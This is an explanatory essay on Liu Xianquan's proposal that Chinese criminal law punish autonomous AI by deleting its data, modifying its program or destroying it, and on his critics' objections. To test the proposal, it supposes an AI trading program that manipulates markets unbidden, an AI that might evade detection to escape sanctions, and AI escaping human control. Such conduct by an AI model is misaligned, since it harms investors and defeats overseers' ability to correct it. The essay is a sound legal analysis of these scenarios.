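# Liu Xianquan's proposal for criminal penalties against AI: deleting data, modifying programs and destruction

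## The starting point in 2017 and 2018: which machines could be offenders, and why no Chinese penalty fits them

Chinese criminal law allows courts to convict human beings and organisations. In 2018 and 2019, Liu Xianquan, a professor of criminal law at East China University of Political Science and Law in Shanghai and a leading specialist in economic crime, argued that the law should one day add a third kind of offender, an artificial intelligence (AI) that acts on its own will. The penalties he proposed included deleting its data, modifying its program and destroying it. No Chinese statute contains his proposal, and Liu held that no such AI yet existed.

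Government policy partly explains the timing. On 20 July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan (translated in DigiChina's *Full Translation*, 2017). The plan made AI a national strategy and set the goal of building up AI laws, ethical norms and safety controls. Criminal lawyers responded. Two of Liu Xianquan's articles, one of them written with Hu Hejia, appeared in the first journal issues of 2018, and many others followed. Liu Renwen, in *知的エージェントをめぐる刑事上のリスク及びその責任帰属*, a study of the criminal risks of intelligent agents, describes an explosion of such work after the plan. Liu Yanhong (2019), in *人工智能法学研究的反智化批判*, a polemic against the trend, also dates the explosion to 2017 and suspects that the policy signal helped cause it. She dismisses much of the work as an academic bubble around false problems.

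Ye Liangfang observed in *人工智能是适格的刑事责任主体吗？* that criminal lawyers, unlike scholars in other disciplines, concentrated on the single question of whether an AI can be a subject of criminal responsibility. Such a subject is a person or entity that the law can convict and punish in its own right. Liu's answer depends on the kind of machine.

### Yesterday, today and tomorrow

Liu sorts machines into three stages: ordinary robots (yesterday), weak AI robots (today) and strong AI robots (tomorrow). He set out the scheme at length in an article of early 2019, available in Japanese as Liu (2021), in *人工知能時代における刑事責任の変遷*. Weak and strong AI robots can do deep learning, the training of layered neural networks on data, but ordinary robots cannot. Only strong AI robots also decide and act on their own consciousness and will, outside their programming. They need not have bodies, since the category includes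 software.

Liu's standard example of an ordinary robot is the cash machine. It can check a password against the bank's records, which he counts as a function of the human brain, but it has no emotion, sensation or language. He therefore puts its "human" share at 10 to 30%. He uses this partial likeness to a human to distinguish fraud from theft. If a thief uses someone else's card and password, the machine makes an error of recognition, so the crime is fraud, just as it would be against a bank clerk. If the machine breaks down and a customer exploits the fault, there is no deception, and the crime is theft. Liu puts the case of Xu Ting in this second category. In 2006 Xu, with about 170 yuan in his account, withdrew more than 170,000 yuan from a faulty cash machine. When someone uses an ordinary robot to commit a crime, only the user is responsible, and the maker is no more to blame than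 the maker of a kitchen knife would be.

Weak AI robots are the machines of Liu's own day, such as Go programs and self-driving cars. He gives them a human share of 50 to 70% and still regards them as tools. Because developers decide what the "human" part can do, responsibility now extends to them as well as to users, and Liu works through the combinations:

- If a developer builds a machine solely for crime and the user knows it, both are guilty of an intentional offence. A user who took the machine for a lawful one is guilty of negligence at most.
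- If the machine has a lawful purpose and the user abuses it, the user is liable. A developer who carelessly left a flaw in the program is liable for negligence where the law set a duty of care.
- If the harm came from the limits of the technology and nobody could have foreseen it, nobody is liable. The law treats it as an accident.

When a self-driving car breaks the traffic rules, Liu places responsibility on its designer, not on a passenger who did not interfere with the car.

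The last item on the list matters because supporters of AI responsibility often appeal to a gap in which serious harm occurs and no human is to blame. At the weak stage, Liu accepts that gap and does not convict the machine to fill it. His answer changes at the strong stage because the machine itself made the decision.

Liu gives strong AI robots a human share of over 90% and allows that it could pass 100%. He would hold such a robot criminally responsible itself. If it acted together with a developer or user, the ordinary rules on accomplices would apply to all of them. His example is David, the robot boy in Steven Spielberg's film *A.I.* He concedes that David is fictional but argues that technology has often caught up with fiction.

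Liu doesn't explain how to measure these percentages, and it is hard to see how anyone could. For the cash machine, the share seems to count how many functions of the brain the device has. For weak AI, his only evidence is about performance. In a 2017 contest, a medical imaging system from two Chinese universities identified rectal cancer in scans slightly more accurately than hospital doctors, and far faster. These are different measures, and only a comparison of performance could give a figure above 100%. The bands also leave gaps, so a machine at 80% belongs to no stage. These problems do not defeat the scheme, because responsibility depends on whether there is an independent will, which Liu's percentages do not measure. He has kept the three stages in later work, including *人工智能时代公民隐私权的刑法保护* (Liu 2025), an article on privacy.

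### Four reasons for treating a machine as an offender

Liu's main reason is that a strong AI robot would have the capacity to recognise and control, which is the ability to understand the nature and consequences of one's conduct and to govern it. Chinese law makes responsibility depend on this capacity. Article 18 of the Criminal Law, for example, exempts a mentally ill person who causes harm while unable to recognise or control his conduct. According to Liu, a strong AI robot would perceive facts through "electronic eyes" and "electronic ears", judge them by the ethical and legal norms in its program, and control its conduct through its computing speed. He does not see the human origin of these norms as an objection, since children also learn their morals from others.

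Liu Xianquan defines a strong AI robot as one that acts on its own consciousness and will, so his conclusion that it can control its conduct largely follows from the definition. Many of his critics deny that anyone could build such a machine. Liu Renwen raises an objection that would apply even if someone did. He argues that capacity is necessary for criminal responsibility but not sufficient. Animals also perceive and control what they do in some sense, and no modern court tries them. On his account, the capacity that matters in law is the ability to understand a social norm as a norm and to hold back because of it. That is a fair requirement, though a strong AI robot as Liu Xianquan describes it would arguably meet it. Liu Renwen also claims that only humans can ultimately be subjects of responsibility, which comes close to assuming what he has to prove.

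Liu's second reason is that Chinese law already punishes organisations, which cannot exist without their members. A strong AI robot would be an individual with a will of its own, so it would resemble a natural person more closely than a company does. Liu therefore sees no ground for punishing companies but exempting such robots.

The comparison between robots and organisations holds for independence of will but fails in nearly every other respect. Liu Renwen points out that human beings form and carry out an organisation's will, that civil and economic law recognised organisations as legal persons before criminal law punished them, and that an organisation keeps the proceeds of its crime. A robot's independence makes it resemble a person, but it also means that no humans form or carry out its will. A robot also has no prior legal standing and no money of its own, so it lacks what made it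 practical to punish companies.

Liu's third reason, that foreign models exist, is the weakest. He cites a 2016 European Parliament proposal, "Article 50(f)", for the idea that advanced robots might become "electronic persons". The reference is slightly wrong. Mady Delvaux (2016) proposed the idea to Parliament's legal affairs committee in paragraph 31(f) of the draft *recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics*. But the wording Liu quotes, which defers the new status to "the long run", matches paragraph 59(f) of the European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), the resolution adopted on 16 February 2017. The adopted text is more tentative than Delvaux's draft. It drops the phrase "specific rights and obligations", which described what electronic persons would have, and adds the word "possibly".

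Electronic personhood was the last of six options that the European Parliament asked the European Commission to study, after others such as compulsory insurance and compensation funds. It concerned only civil liability. The electronic person would be "responsible for making good any damage", which means paying compensation. The resolution does not suggest trying or punishing a robot, and three paragraphs before listing the options, Parliament had declared that for the present "the responsibility must lie with a human and not a robot".

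The resolution also did not make law. It passed by 451 votes to 138, with 20 abstentions, according to the summary in the European Parliament's *Civil law rules on robotics*, but it contained only recommendations. The Commission could decline them if it justified the refusal, as the law firm Dentons explained at the time. The EU did not go on to adopt electronic personhood. In October 2020 Parliament found it unnecessary to give AI systems legal personality, in a new resolution on civil liability for AI, and the EU's AI Act of 2024 places its duties on the people and companies that develop, supply or use such systems.

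Liu's other foreign model is Sophia, a humanoid robot to which Saudi Arabia granted citizenship in October 2017. Liu Renwen reports that AI scientists and others regarded such grants as publicity stunts. Even taken at face value, the example gives Liu Xianquan's proposal little support. He admits that Sophia comes nowhere near having a will of its own, which makes it a tool under his own classification. Saudi Arabia's grant therefore did not follow his principle that legal standing should depend on will.

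The last reason is precautionary, and it explains why Liu wanted to settle the matter before any strong AI robot existed. The physicist Stephen Hawking had warned that AI might end human civilisation, while Li Yanhong, the head of the Chinese technology company Baidu, had told a trade fair in May 2018 that AI could not threaten human safety. Liu sides with Hawking because he thinks businessmen want a free hand to make money. He admits that some scientists also disagree with Hawking, but answers with the saying that it is better to believe a thing exists than to believe it does not. Liu argues that if lawyers prepare for strong AI and it never comes, they will only have worried for nothing, whereas if it comes and they have not prepared, people may have no time left to legislate, or the machines may already control them.

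This is a reasonable argument for thinking ahead, and the slowness of criminal legislation supports it. It is weaker as an argument for Liu Xianquan's own proposal. Preparing takes up scholars' time, and Liu Yanhong complains that the fashion for AI offenders drew legal scholars away from real questions. More seriously, the argument supports preparation in general, not punishment in particular. Legislators could also prepare by requiring strict licensing of developers or creating a legal power to shut a system down, and neither requires a court to find a machine guilty. Hawking feared that people would lose control of AI, but that doesn't show that the AI would deserve blame. To show that, Liu Xianquan has to rely on his first reason.

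### The penalties in the Criminal Law

If a court did find a strong AI robot guilty, however, it would have to choose a sentence from the closed list in the Criminal Law. Article 33 contains five principal penalties. Article 34 adds three supplementary ones, which a court may impose alongside a principal penalty or alone.

| Penalty | What it consists of | What the offender must have |
|---|---|---|
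| Public surveillance | Three months to two years under supervision, outside prison | Liberty |
| Criminal detention | One to six months in custody | Liberty |
| Fixed-term imprisonment | Normally six months to fifteen years | Liberty |
| Life imprisonment | Custody without a fixed end | Liberty and a lifespan |
| Death | Execution, at once or after a two-year reprieve | A life |
| Fine | Payment to the state | Property |
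| Deprivation of political rights | Loss of the vote, of public office and of freedoms such as speech and assembly | Political rights |
| Confiscation of property | Loss of some or all personal property | Property |

Article 35 adds deportation, for foreigners only.

Liu reports an objection that opponents of AI responsibility base on this list. They argue that a machine is not alive, so it has no right to life or to the liberty that comes with it, and nobody plans to give it property or political rights. A court that convicted an AI would therefore have no penalty to impose. Di Ye likewise concluded in *The Challenge of Artificial Intelligence to China's Penal System* that the existing penalties cannot regulate AI effectively.

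None of the penalties in Chinese criminal law fits a machine. Imprisonment punishes people by taking some of their limited years, but a program halted for five years and then restarted would have lost nothing it could notice. Software without a body cannot be locked up, and copies of it may be running elsewhere. If a machine owns nothing, its owner has to pay any fine, so the fine punishes the owner. A machine cannot be deprived of political rights, because those belong to citizens. The death penalty seems closest to something one could do to a program, but Chinese procedure provides for shooting or injection. A judge could not simply read "deletion" into it, because Article 3 of the Criminal Law ties both conviction and punishment to what the statute lays down.

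Liu agrees that no existing Chinese penalty fits an AI, but he does not accept that an AI therefore cannot be an offender. He argues that his opponents have the order backwards. A legislature first decides which conduct is a crime and then finds a penalty for it, as China's did when it brought organisations into the Criminal Law even though a company cannot be imprisoned. In Liu's view, if an AI acting on its own will did grave harm to society, the lack of a suitable penalty would be a defect in the list of penalties, and the legislature should add new ones designed for a thing made of data and code.

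## The proposal of 2018 and 2019: the new sanctions and the legal case for them

Liu Xianquan's first list of new penalties had three entries, which he and Hu Hejia proposed in the first 2018 issue of the law journal *法学*. Their critics report the list in nearly the same words. Liu Renwen lists data deletion, program modification and complete disposal. Ye lists data deletion, program modification and permanent destruction without naming an author for them, and calls them "stepped" penalties, presumably because each is harsher than the last.

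In the same year Liu published an article on the legal basis for rebuilding the penalty system (人工智能时代我国刑罚体系重构的法理基础) in another journal, *法律科学*. Neither critic discusses it, and Liu does not cite it in his early 2019 article, which sets out his scheme at length. The definitions of the individual sanctions come from the 2019 article.

Liu meant the scheme for the future. He separated the law as it stands (*lex lata*) from the law as it ought to be (*lex ferenda*) and put penalties for AI in the second category. For legislators at the time, he proposed other measures, none of which would punish a machine: technical standards and vetting for developers, rules on who is responsible for accidents such as self-driving crashes, and a duty to dispose of data that identify people. He also wanted AI legislation to put encouraging the technology ahead of restraining it.

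### The scheme of 2019

By 2019 Liu was dividing strong AI robots into those with a body and those without. He regards the program of an AI without a body as the equivalent of a human life, and he thinks a robot with a body depends on that body for its existence. He proposes a different set of three sanctions for each group, and a court would choose among the three according to how much the offence harmed society.

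| Offender | Sanction | What the state does |
|---|---|---|
| AI without a body | Data deletion | Removes the data the AI needs to commit the offence, so that it can no longer commit it |
| AI without a body | Program modification | Limits the AI's learning and its access to data, so that it loses its independent capacity to recognise and control and can act only under human control |
| AI without a body | Program deletion | Erases all of the AI's programs and so ends its existence |
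| Robot with a body | Restriction of liberty | Limits the space in which the robot can move, and enters ethical and legal rules into it again |
| Robot with a body | Deprivation of liberty | Confines the robot, and enters the rules again during the confinement |
| Robot with a body | Physical destruction | Destroys a robot that nobody can educate or reform |

The permanent destruction of the first version has therefore become two sanctions, one for programs and one for bodies.

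Liu also allows for further penalties if AI's legal status or abilities change. If the law ever gives AI property, courts could fine it or confiscate what it owns. If the law gives AI political rights or other legal qualifications, courts could take those away. Courts could impose these penalties alone or on top of another sanction, as with the supplementary penalties for humans. If advances in the life sciences and neuroscience produce robots with human-like emotions and a sense of touch, Liu would consider applying the existing human penalties to them. The reasoning seems to be that a penalty can only take from offenders what they have, which for a program is its data and code.

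Liu compares program deletion to the death penalty and data deletion to cutting off a murderer's hands. The second comparison is a strange choice for a penal reformer. Chu Huaizhi (1997), in *刑罚现代化*, an article on modernising punishment, counts the move from punishing the body to imprisonment as an advance in civilisation. Liu doesn't explain why an AI similar enough to a human to be guilty should receive a kind of punishment that the law no longer uses on humans, probably because the AI he has in mind feels nothing. But the comparison does make clear that data deletion is meant to take away an ability, whether or not the offender minds losing it.

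Data deletion is also the sanction that Liu's examples support best. He describes Norman, a system that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology trained in 2018 on images and texts about death. Norman then gave morbid descriptions of whatever it was shown. Liu concedes that Norman has no will of its own. But if data can shift a system's conduct in one direction, removing data could plausibly shift it back.

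Re-entering ethical and legal rules looks weaker. Liu retells the 2004 film *I, Robot*, in which manufacturers build three laws into every robot, beginning with a ban on harming people. As the robots learn, they reinterpret the laws, conclude that war will destroy humanity, and lock people in their homes to protect them. Their offence came from how they interpreted rules they already had, so entering the same rules again would not obviously help.

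Dividing the sanctions by whether an AI has a body causes a further problem. A robot with a body also runs on a program, yet Liu does not list data deletion or program modification among the sanctions for it. He does allow rules to be re-entered, which surely changes what the robot runs on, but he calls this education and reform. A robot with a body could therefore finish its sentence as an independent agent with better rules, while a bodiless AI that had done the same harm could finish its sentence as a tool. Liu does not explain why having a body should give an offender this second chance. Destroying the body also does not end the robot if a copy of its program exists elsewhere. A legislature could fix most of this by letting courts use both sets of sanctions on a robot with a body.

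Liu also gives two tests for when a court should order destruction, and they can conflict. He first ties the choice of sanction to the harm done, then reserves destruction for robots that are beyond reform. A robot that caused a massacre might be easy to correct, while one that repeatedly committed petty offences might be impossible to correct. He does not say which test would take precedence.

### An invented case: the trading program

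Liu does not apply his sanctions to a specific case, so the case here is invented. He does discuss trading at the weak-AI stage, when people can use AI to trade at high speed, move prices abnormally and take other investors' money at very little risk. He thinks this does far more damage to the market than ordinary manipulation, and he treats the people who do it as the offenders. He contrasts them with the operators of robo-advisers, which suggest investments to suit a client's goals and appetite for risk and which he regards as lawful.

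Liu (2026), in *人工智能时代滥用技术优势交易行为的刑法规制*, still looks for a human offender. He proposes that the Criminal Law name the abuse of a "technical advantage" as a form of market manipulation. To establish intent, a court would first check whether the trades were objectively abnormal, then examine the technology for signs of what the person behind it meant to do.

Suppose a fund uses a program designed to sell large holdings of shares gradually, without disturbing the price. The program is a strong AI robot in Liu's sense, and it decides by itself to place huge buy orders that it never means to complete. Other traders see the orders, and the price rises. The program sells the fund's shares at the higher price and cancels the orders. Neither the developers nor the fund told it to do this or could have foreseen it. Under Article 182 of the Criminal Law, a human who manipulated the market like this could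 go to prison for up to five years, or for five to ten in the most serious cases, and pay a fine.

With data deletion, the court would remove the data the program needed for the offence. That might include the trading records from which it had learned how other investors react to large orders. The program would keep its will and could go on trading. But the same records probably help it sell shares lawfully, so deleting them would make it worse at that too. Unless someone also restricted its access to new data, the program could learn from the market how to commit the offence again.

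Program modification would prevent that. The court would limit what the program could learn and which data it could obtain, and restrict it to trading rules set by humans. The fund would still have a working program, though a less inventive one. Program deletion would leave the fund without the program, and the court would have to make sure the whole program was erased.

Liu's only guide for choosing among the three penalties is the harm to society. A judge sentencing a human manipulator can set a prison term of months or years according to the scale of the trading and the profit. Liu's scheme has no step between deleting some of a program's data and removing its independent will, unless the court varies how much data it deletes. The profit is a separate difficulty. The program owns nothing, so fining it would be meaningless. The state would have to recover the money from the fund's account,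 though in this case the fund committed no crime.

Program modification would also have an odd effect in this case, because by Liu's own definition it removes the capacity that makes a strong AI robot responsible. Once the court has carried out the sentence, the program still runs, but it is a weak AI robot and so only a tool. If it manipulated the market again, the court could not hold it responsible and would have to look for a negligent developer or a guilty user.

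Program modification can leave no offender behind and still be a coherent penalty, as the death penalty is. But this undermines Liu's ranking of the sanctions by severity. If what matters about a strong AI robot is its will, then modifying its program is as final as deleting it, and the difference matters mainly to the owner, who keeps a usable program only after modification. Liu might answer that a modified program's capacity could be restored, as a prisoner can be released. However, he does not provide for restoration, and a state that had just removed a dangerous will would have little reason to put it back.

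Program modification is arguably the best of the three as a safety measure, because it removes the danger and keeps a useful machine. It works less well as a punishment, because the AI that deserved the punishment does not survive the modification.

### Hallevy and Kaplan

Before Liu, the Israeli criminal lawyer Gabriel Hallevy had adapted human penalties to AI in a 2010 article, *The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities*. For each penalty, he asked what it takes from a person and looked for a measure that would take the same from an AI. He replaced the death penalty with deletion of the software, and imprisonment with a fixed period out of use. An AI with no money to pay a fine would work for the community instead.

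Hallevy's deletion is essentially Liu's program deletion, and his penalty of taking an AI out of use for a period resembles what Liu proposes for robots with bodies. Their methods differ most for software. Hallevy adapts human penalties, while Liu starts from what the program is made of and so arrives at program modification, a sanction with no close human counterpart.

Data deletion more closely resembles a proposal by the American AI expert Jerry Kaplan, whom Ye cites for the view that the best punishment for a synthetic intelligence is forced amnesia, meaning the deletion of its database of events. Liu Xianquan, however, would delete the data the machine needs to offend. In the trading case, that would be whatever data made the scheme possible, rather than the record of past trades. The two measures would overlap only if the program needed that record to reoffend. Liu Renwen asks whether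 erasing an AI's "criminal memory" would keep it from offending again, but this question fits Kaplan's proposal better than Liu Xianquan's 2019 definition.

Ye groups Hallevy's 2013 book *When Robots Kill* with Liu and Hu, quoting it as an example of the same position. Liu's 2019 notes cite neither Hallevy nor Kaplan, so they provide no evidence that he borrowed from either.

### Does crime come before penalty?

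Liu answers the missing-penalty objection by arguing that a legislature settles the crime first and the penalty afterwards, and his legal case for the new sanctions rests on this answer. Chu had described the order differently in 1997, while China was revising the Criminal Law. He accepted that crime is by nature the cause and penalty the effect, but thought the relation was reversed for a legislature. In his view, harmful conduct becomes a crime in law only when the state decides that it needs a penalty, and it stops being a crime when the state no longer thinks so, even if it is still harmful.

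The objection Liu was answering still fails on Chu's account, because the state can decide that some conduct needs a penalty before it has a suitable one, and then create it. But Chu's account makes Liu's task harder. Liu leaves the choice of penalty until after the law has recognised the offender. If Chu is right, a legislature must first be satisfied that punishing an AI would serve some purpose that other measures would not. The harm an AI does and the will behind it are not enough to show this.

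Liu supports his own order with the history of unit crime, the Chinese term for crime by a company, institution or other organisation. The Criminal Law of 1979 did not provide for it. According to Liu, an important reason was that none of the principal penalties could apply directly to an organisation. As the economy grew, organisations committed more crimes, and the legislature eventually added unit crime to the code of 1997 through a system of double punishment.

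The statutes support this outline but complicate its lesson. The Customs Law of 1987 already let courts fine organisations for smuggling, ten years before the 1997 code. The legislature also didn't have to invent a penalty, because the 1979 code already listed the fine as a supplementary penalty that courts could impose alone. Articles 30 and 31 of the 1997 code added a general rule that organisations can be offenders, and that a court will normally fine the organisation and punish the people responsible within it. Liu describes this as a reform of how courts apply penalties. He also quotes the criminal lawyer Ma Kechang, who thought that the law could create new penalties especially for organisations, though the 1997 code did not do so.

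The precedent supports Liu's case for recognising AI as a new kind of offender, because China recognised organisations as offenders despite having no suitable principal penalty for them. It gives less support to creating new kinds of penalty. A legislature can create them, but an existing penalty worked for organisations, whereas Liu has to invent new ones for machines that own nothing. Organisations were also already committing crimes when the legislature acted, while Liu was proposing penalties for an offender that did not exist.

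Liu Renwen (2023) also supports changing the list of penalties, but on quite different grounds. In *再法典化背景下我国刑法犯罪法律后果体系的完善*, he endorses the complaint that China's system of criminal sanctions has largely kept its original framework for more than forty years while crime has changed enormously. He wants more kinds of penalty and a code with two tracks, one for penalties and one for security measures. A security measure is a state measure that guards against a danger, requires no guilt and expresses no blame.

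This distinction matters for Liu Xianquan's proposal, because adding a sanction to the Criminal Law does not make it a penalty. In 2015 the legislature let courts bar certain offenders from their occupation, normally for three to five years. It put this ban in Article 37-1, outside the lists of principal and supplementary penalties, and it could do the same with data deletion. The history of unit crime cannot show that Liu's sanctions belong on the list of penalties, since units are punished with fines, and nobody doubted that a fine was a penalty.

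Qiu Xinglong (1998), in *撩开刑罚的面纱*, an essay on the functions of punishment, writes that penalties act on people and not on things. By this traditional test, if an AI is a thing, erasing its data is no more a penalty than scrapping a dangerous car. But Liu's central claim is that a strong AI robot would no longer be a mere thing, and a definition from 1998 can hardly settle that. Qiu also insists that penalties affect every member of society, not only offenders and people likely to offend. A supporter of Liu could use this to argue that sentencing an AI would be a public act with effects on people. Those effects would have to come from the trial and condemnation, though, because an engineer could delete the same data without either.

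Liu's definitions give the sanctions features of both penalties and security measures. He grades the sanctions for software by the harm the AI has already done, as one would expect of a penalty, whereas a security measure would depend on the harm the AI was likely to do next. But he defines data deletion and program modification entirely by what the AI will be unable to do afterwards, and he reserves physical destruction for robots that nobody can reform. If the trading program had manipulated the market once, causing enormous losses, and for some reason could never do so again, it would receive a severe sanction under his grading, but deleting its data or modifying its program would remove no danger.

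## Objections from 2018 to 2020, and Liu's replies

Liu Xianquan's critics mostly accepted that people could delete an AI's data, modify its program or destroy it, but they denied that this would be punishment. Some proposed doing the same things under another legal name.

### Fear and pain

Ye, writing in 2019, starts from two classic accounts of how punishment prevents crime. The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham held that pleasure and pain govern what people do. The German jurist Paul Johann Anselm von Feuerbach held that the law stops would-be offenders by threatening them with something worse than leaving their desire unsatisfied. Both accounts assume that offenders can want and fear things. In Ye's view, an AI takes no pleasure in crime and feels no pain in punishment, so deleting its data, modifying its program or permanently destroying it cannot frighten it. He considers affective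 computing, which tries to enable computers to recognise and express emotion, but regards the result as calculation that imitates feeling.

Some supporters of AI responsibility point out that courts once tried animals. In 1522, for example, a church court in Autun tried rats for eating the district's barley. Ye answers that the animals could not connect the trial with what they had done, so it could not deter them. Shi Fang had already written in 2018, in a passage that Liu Renwen quotes, that punishing a machine would not at present console victims either.

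Liu Xianquan's sanctions take away an AI's ability to offend, which is a recognised aim of punishment and does not depend on fear. A prison sentence likewise protects the public even from a burglar who isn't afraid of prison.

Liu could also have replied that deterrence may not require fear. Suppose the invented trading program exists to maximise its fund's gains. It calculates that manipulating the market would bring in 100 million yuan, that the chance of conviction is 30%, and that program modification would cost the fund 500 million yuan in future gains. The expected loss is 150 million yuan, which exceeds the gain, so the program does not manipulate the market. It has compared two evils, as Feuerbach's theory requires, without fearing either. Such deterrence works only on an AI that knows the law and has lasting goals that the sanction would frustrate. The threat of the sanction also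 gives the AI a reason to avoid detection. If the program could cut the chance of conviction to 10%, the expected loss would fall to 50 million yuan, less than the gain from the crime.

Liu Xianquan's article does not address victims. He could argue that a trial publicly establishes what happened, which matters to many victims, but a public inquiry could do that too.

### Ye on ability and consciousness

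Ye thinks the question of punishing strong AI robots is moot because, in his view, nobody will ever build one. His arguments about what machines can do and about consciousness have held up very differently.

In 2019 Ye held that AI was capable only in single fields. Deep Blue had won at chess and AlphaGo at Go through vast data and brute calculation, which he compared to winning a spelling contest with a team looking up the words. He argued that a machine had no knowledge beyond its database, and that common sense, such as a three-year-old's knowledge that moving a block does not change its colour, was almost impossible to model. He saw no way, in theory or in technology, for AI to learn something genuinely new.

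Later systems have made these claims outdated. A single language model now writes software, translates, and answers everyday questions that nobody entered in a database, and AI systems have produced new mathematical results.

Ye's claims about consciousness remain disputed. He argues that engineers cannot put consciousness into a machine and that it cannot arise there by itself. Nobody understands how the brain produces consciousness. Even if scientists found out, he says, a silicon machine would not grow up and live among people, which is how human consciousness forms. Better performance does not refute this, since a system might solve problems without experiencing anything. But Ye's argument does not prove that machine consciousness is impossible, because nobody can know that silicon rules out consciousness without knowing how consciousness arises.

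The legal dispute is about this second part, the capacity for control. Ye concedes that an AI may one day match or exceed people at recognising what it is doing. But he thinks it will never have any capacity for control, because control requires free will and free will requires consciousness. Liu Xianquan replies that gradual change can add up to a sudden change in kind. That happens in some cases, but his reply does not show that it will happen with AI.

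The German criminal lawyer Eric Hilgendorf has offered supporters a better answer. Courts convict people without proving that they have free will, which they treat as a necessary assumption. They look instead for such things as intention, awareness of wrongdoing and the absence of an excuse. Hilgendorf would allow them to do the same with machines. *生成式人工智能的发展与刑事责任能力的生成* (2024), an article on generative AI, goes further and presumes that systems such as ChatGPT may have free will because they may be subject to moral law as well as natural law. The mere possibility that they are subject to moral law is weak support for that presumption. Judges can at least assume that a human defendant makes choices much as they do, but they have no such basis for assuming free will in a machine.

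### Whose loss is it?

Zhou Mingchuan argued in 2019 that even if strong AI had already arrived, new penalties for it would achieve little. According to Liu Renwen, Zhou reasoned that sanctions such as data deletion cause no suffering and take away no right, but only restrict the owner's property. Yu Chong's 2019 article on preventing AI crime through company compliance, *刑事合规视野下人工智能的刑法评价进路*, likewise classes the deletion of a program as a technical measure.

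Liu Yanhong observes that repair centres routinely delete, replace and correct data in electronic products. The only justification a repair needs is that it works, and it doesn't require a criminal conviction. Regulators have also ordered companies to delete models without treating the models as offenders.

The everyday use of deletion is weaker evidence against Liu Xianquan's proposal than Liu Yanhong thinks. The state can lock people up to punish them or to stop them spreading a disease, and the use of quarantine does not show that prison is not a punishment. But both take away a person's liberty, which the law protects, and Zhou argues that an AI has nothing comparable to lose. Liu Xianquan compares a program to a human life, but this comparison does not give the AI a right to its program. His main sanctions would take something from the AI only if the law gave it a right to keep its data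 and code, which he does not propose.

Liu Yanhong asks whether such a right would require developers to get an AI's consent before altering its program, and whether they could still own it. A routine update might wrong the AI if the law protected its data, but without that protection, deletion would harm only the owner. Liu Xianquan could reply that only strong AI would have the right, and that a court's sentence could override it, as it can a person's liberty. The fund in the trading example would then no longer own its program in the ordinary sense, and few companies would pay to develop something on those terms.

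Yu also accuses supporters of reasoning in the wrong order when they argue that an AI can be responsible because it can undergo a sanction. This criticism does not apply to Liu Xianquan, who starts from an AI's capacity to recognise and control its conduct.

### The people behind an organisation

Liu Xianquan answered his critics in a second 2019 article, in the journal *法学评论*. Liu Renwen quotes its argument that life cannot be a necessary condition of responsibility. Liu Xianquan wrote that the greatest difference between a person and an intelligent robot is that the person is alive, but that the law punishes organisations even though they are not alive either.

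This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that being lifeless is enough to exclude a machine. But it does not explain why punishing organisations works, and Ye thinks the explanation counts against punishing AI. He argues that the law created companies to limit the risks individuals run in business, and that a fine on a company is really a fine on its shareholders, who then have a reason to improve its management. In his view, the fine still deters because people feel the loss. Liu Yanhong shares Liu Renwen's objection that an organisation's will, unlike a strong AI's, comes from human beings.

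Ye's explanation is hard to reconcile with Zhou's objection. Zhou dismisses data deletion because the owner bears the loss, but Ye thinks company fines work for that same reason. If a court deleted the fund's trading program, the fund's managers would have much the same reason to be careful next time as the shareholders of a fined company. This defends the comparison with organisations, but it doesn't help Liu Xianquan much, because the deterrent effect no longer depends on the AI's own will. A legislature that wanted funds to be more careful could fine them for poor supervision instead.

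### Could the sanctions work?

Liu Renwen asks why, if modifying a program prevents crime, nobody modified it at the design stage. He adds that designers could also have required the AI to avoid harming people, or to destroy itself if it did. Since the proposal's supporters fear that AI might escape human control and enslave or exterminate humanity, he also asks whether people would still have the power to destroy an AI that had committed a serious crime. Liu Yanhong doubts that a more intelligent species would accept a plan drawn up by today's lawyers, and suggests that it would instead be making laws for humans.

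A reasonable answer to Liu Renwen's question about design is that engineers often discover a fault only when it causes an accident, and can correct it then even though they could not have foreseen it. Program modification would also take away the AI's independence, which may be what its buyer paid for. Liu Xianquan wants designers to write human morality into intelligent robots from the start, so the sanctions would apply where that had failed. But the question also raises the earlier issue of whether anyone should be allowed to build an AI whose independence a court may later have to remove.

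The question about power is harder for Liu Xianquan. The early legislation he calls for would authorize a court to destroy an AI, but it would not ensure that anyone could do so. His sanctions would work against an AI that, like most human offenders, had its own will but could not resist the authorities. They would be useless against an AI that had escaped control, which is the danger he relies on to argue that the matter is urgent. Liu Renwen's own solution has the same limit because it also depends on officials being able to delete or destroy the machine.

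Ye uses human power over machines in the opposite way, arguing that an AI has no free will if people can always switch it off. That does not follow, because a prisoner still has a will even though guards can stop him from doing almost anything.

### The charge of speculation

Huang Yunbo objected in 2018 that predictions about strong AI were guesswork, and Liu Xianquan quotes the objection in order to reject it. Huang thought experts could foresee the future of AI little better than anyone else. Liu Yanhong went much further in 2019 and called the research "anti-intellectual", by which she meant that it went against common sense. For example, scholars had presented crimes involving cash machines as a problem of the AI age, although China had used cash machines since 1987. She also criticised them for building theories on the death of a worker at a Volkswagen plant in Germany in 2015. She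 said that the robot that killed him was an ordinary machine running its automatic routine, and that by the same reasoning lawyers should have started studying AI when tractors first injured farmers.

She also attacks the precautionary saying Liu Xianquan relies on, that it is better to believe a thing exists. She asks whether lawyers should also write rules for aliens and Iron Man if that is a reason to legislate.

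Liu Xianquan does not count cash machines as AI, so the complaint about them does not apply to him. The comparison with aliens is also unfair, because many companies are trying to build more capable AI and there is no similar effort to create aliens. But Liu Yanhong is right that the saying itself sets no limit. A legislature needs some idea of how likely the danger is to decide how much preparation is worthwhile, and Liu Xianquan gives none. In 2020 he answered his critics again in the journal *法学*, describing their attacks as "pseudo-criticism" in the article's title.

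Liu Renwen takes a position between theirs. He rejects the idea of AI offenders, but he thinks the danger is real and that Liu Yanhong has gone from one extreme to the other. He cites the same Volkswagen accident and the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. He also cites a 2015 Chinese case in which offenders obtained personal information by using AI to defeat the image tests that websites use to block automated programs. He accepts that criminal law should be restrained, but he doesn't think this means keeping its scope as small as possible. Where existing doctrine cannot handle a new danger, he wants scholars to propose new laws.

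These examples show that machines can kill and that criminals can use AI. None involved a machine with a will of its own, so they justify concern about AI in general more than they justify any rule about strong AI.

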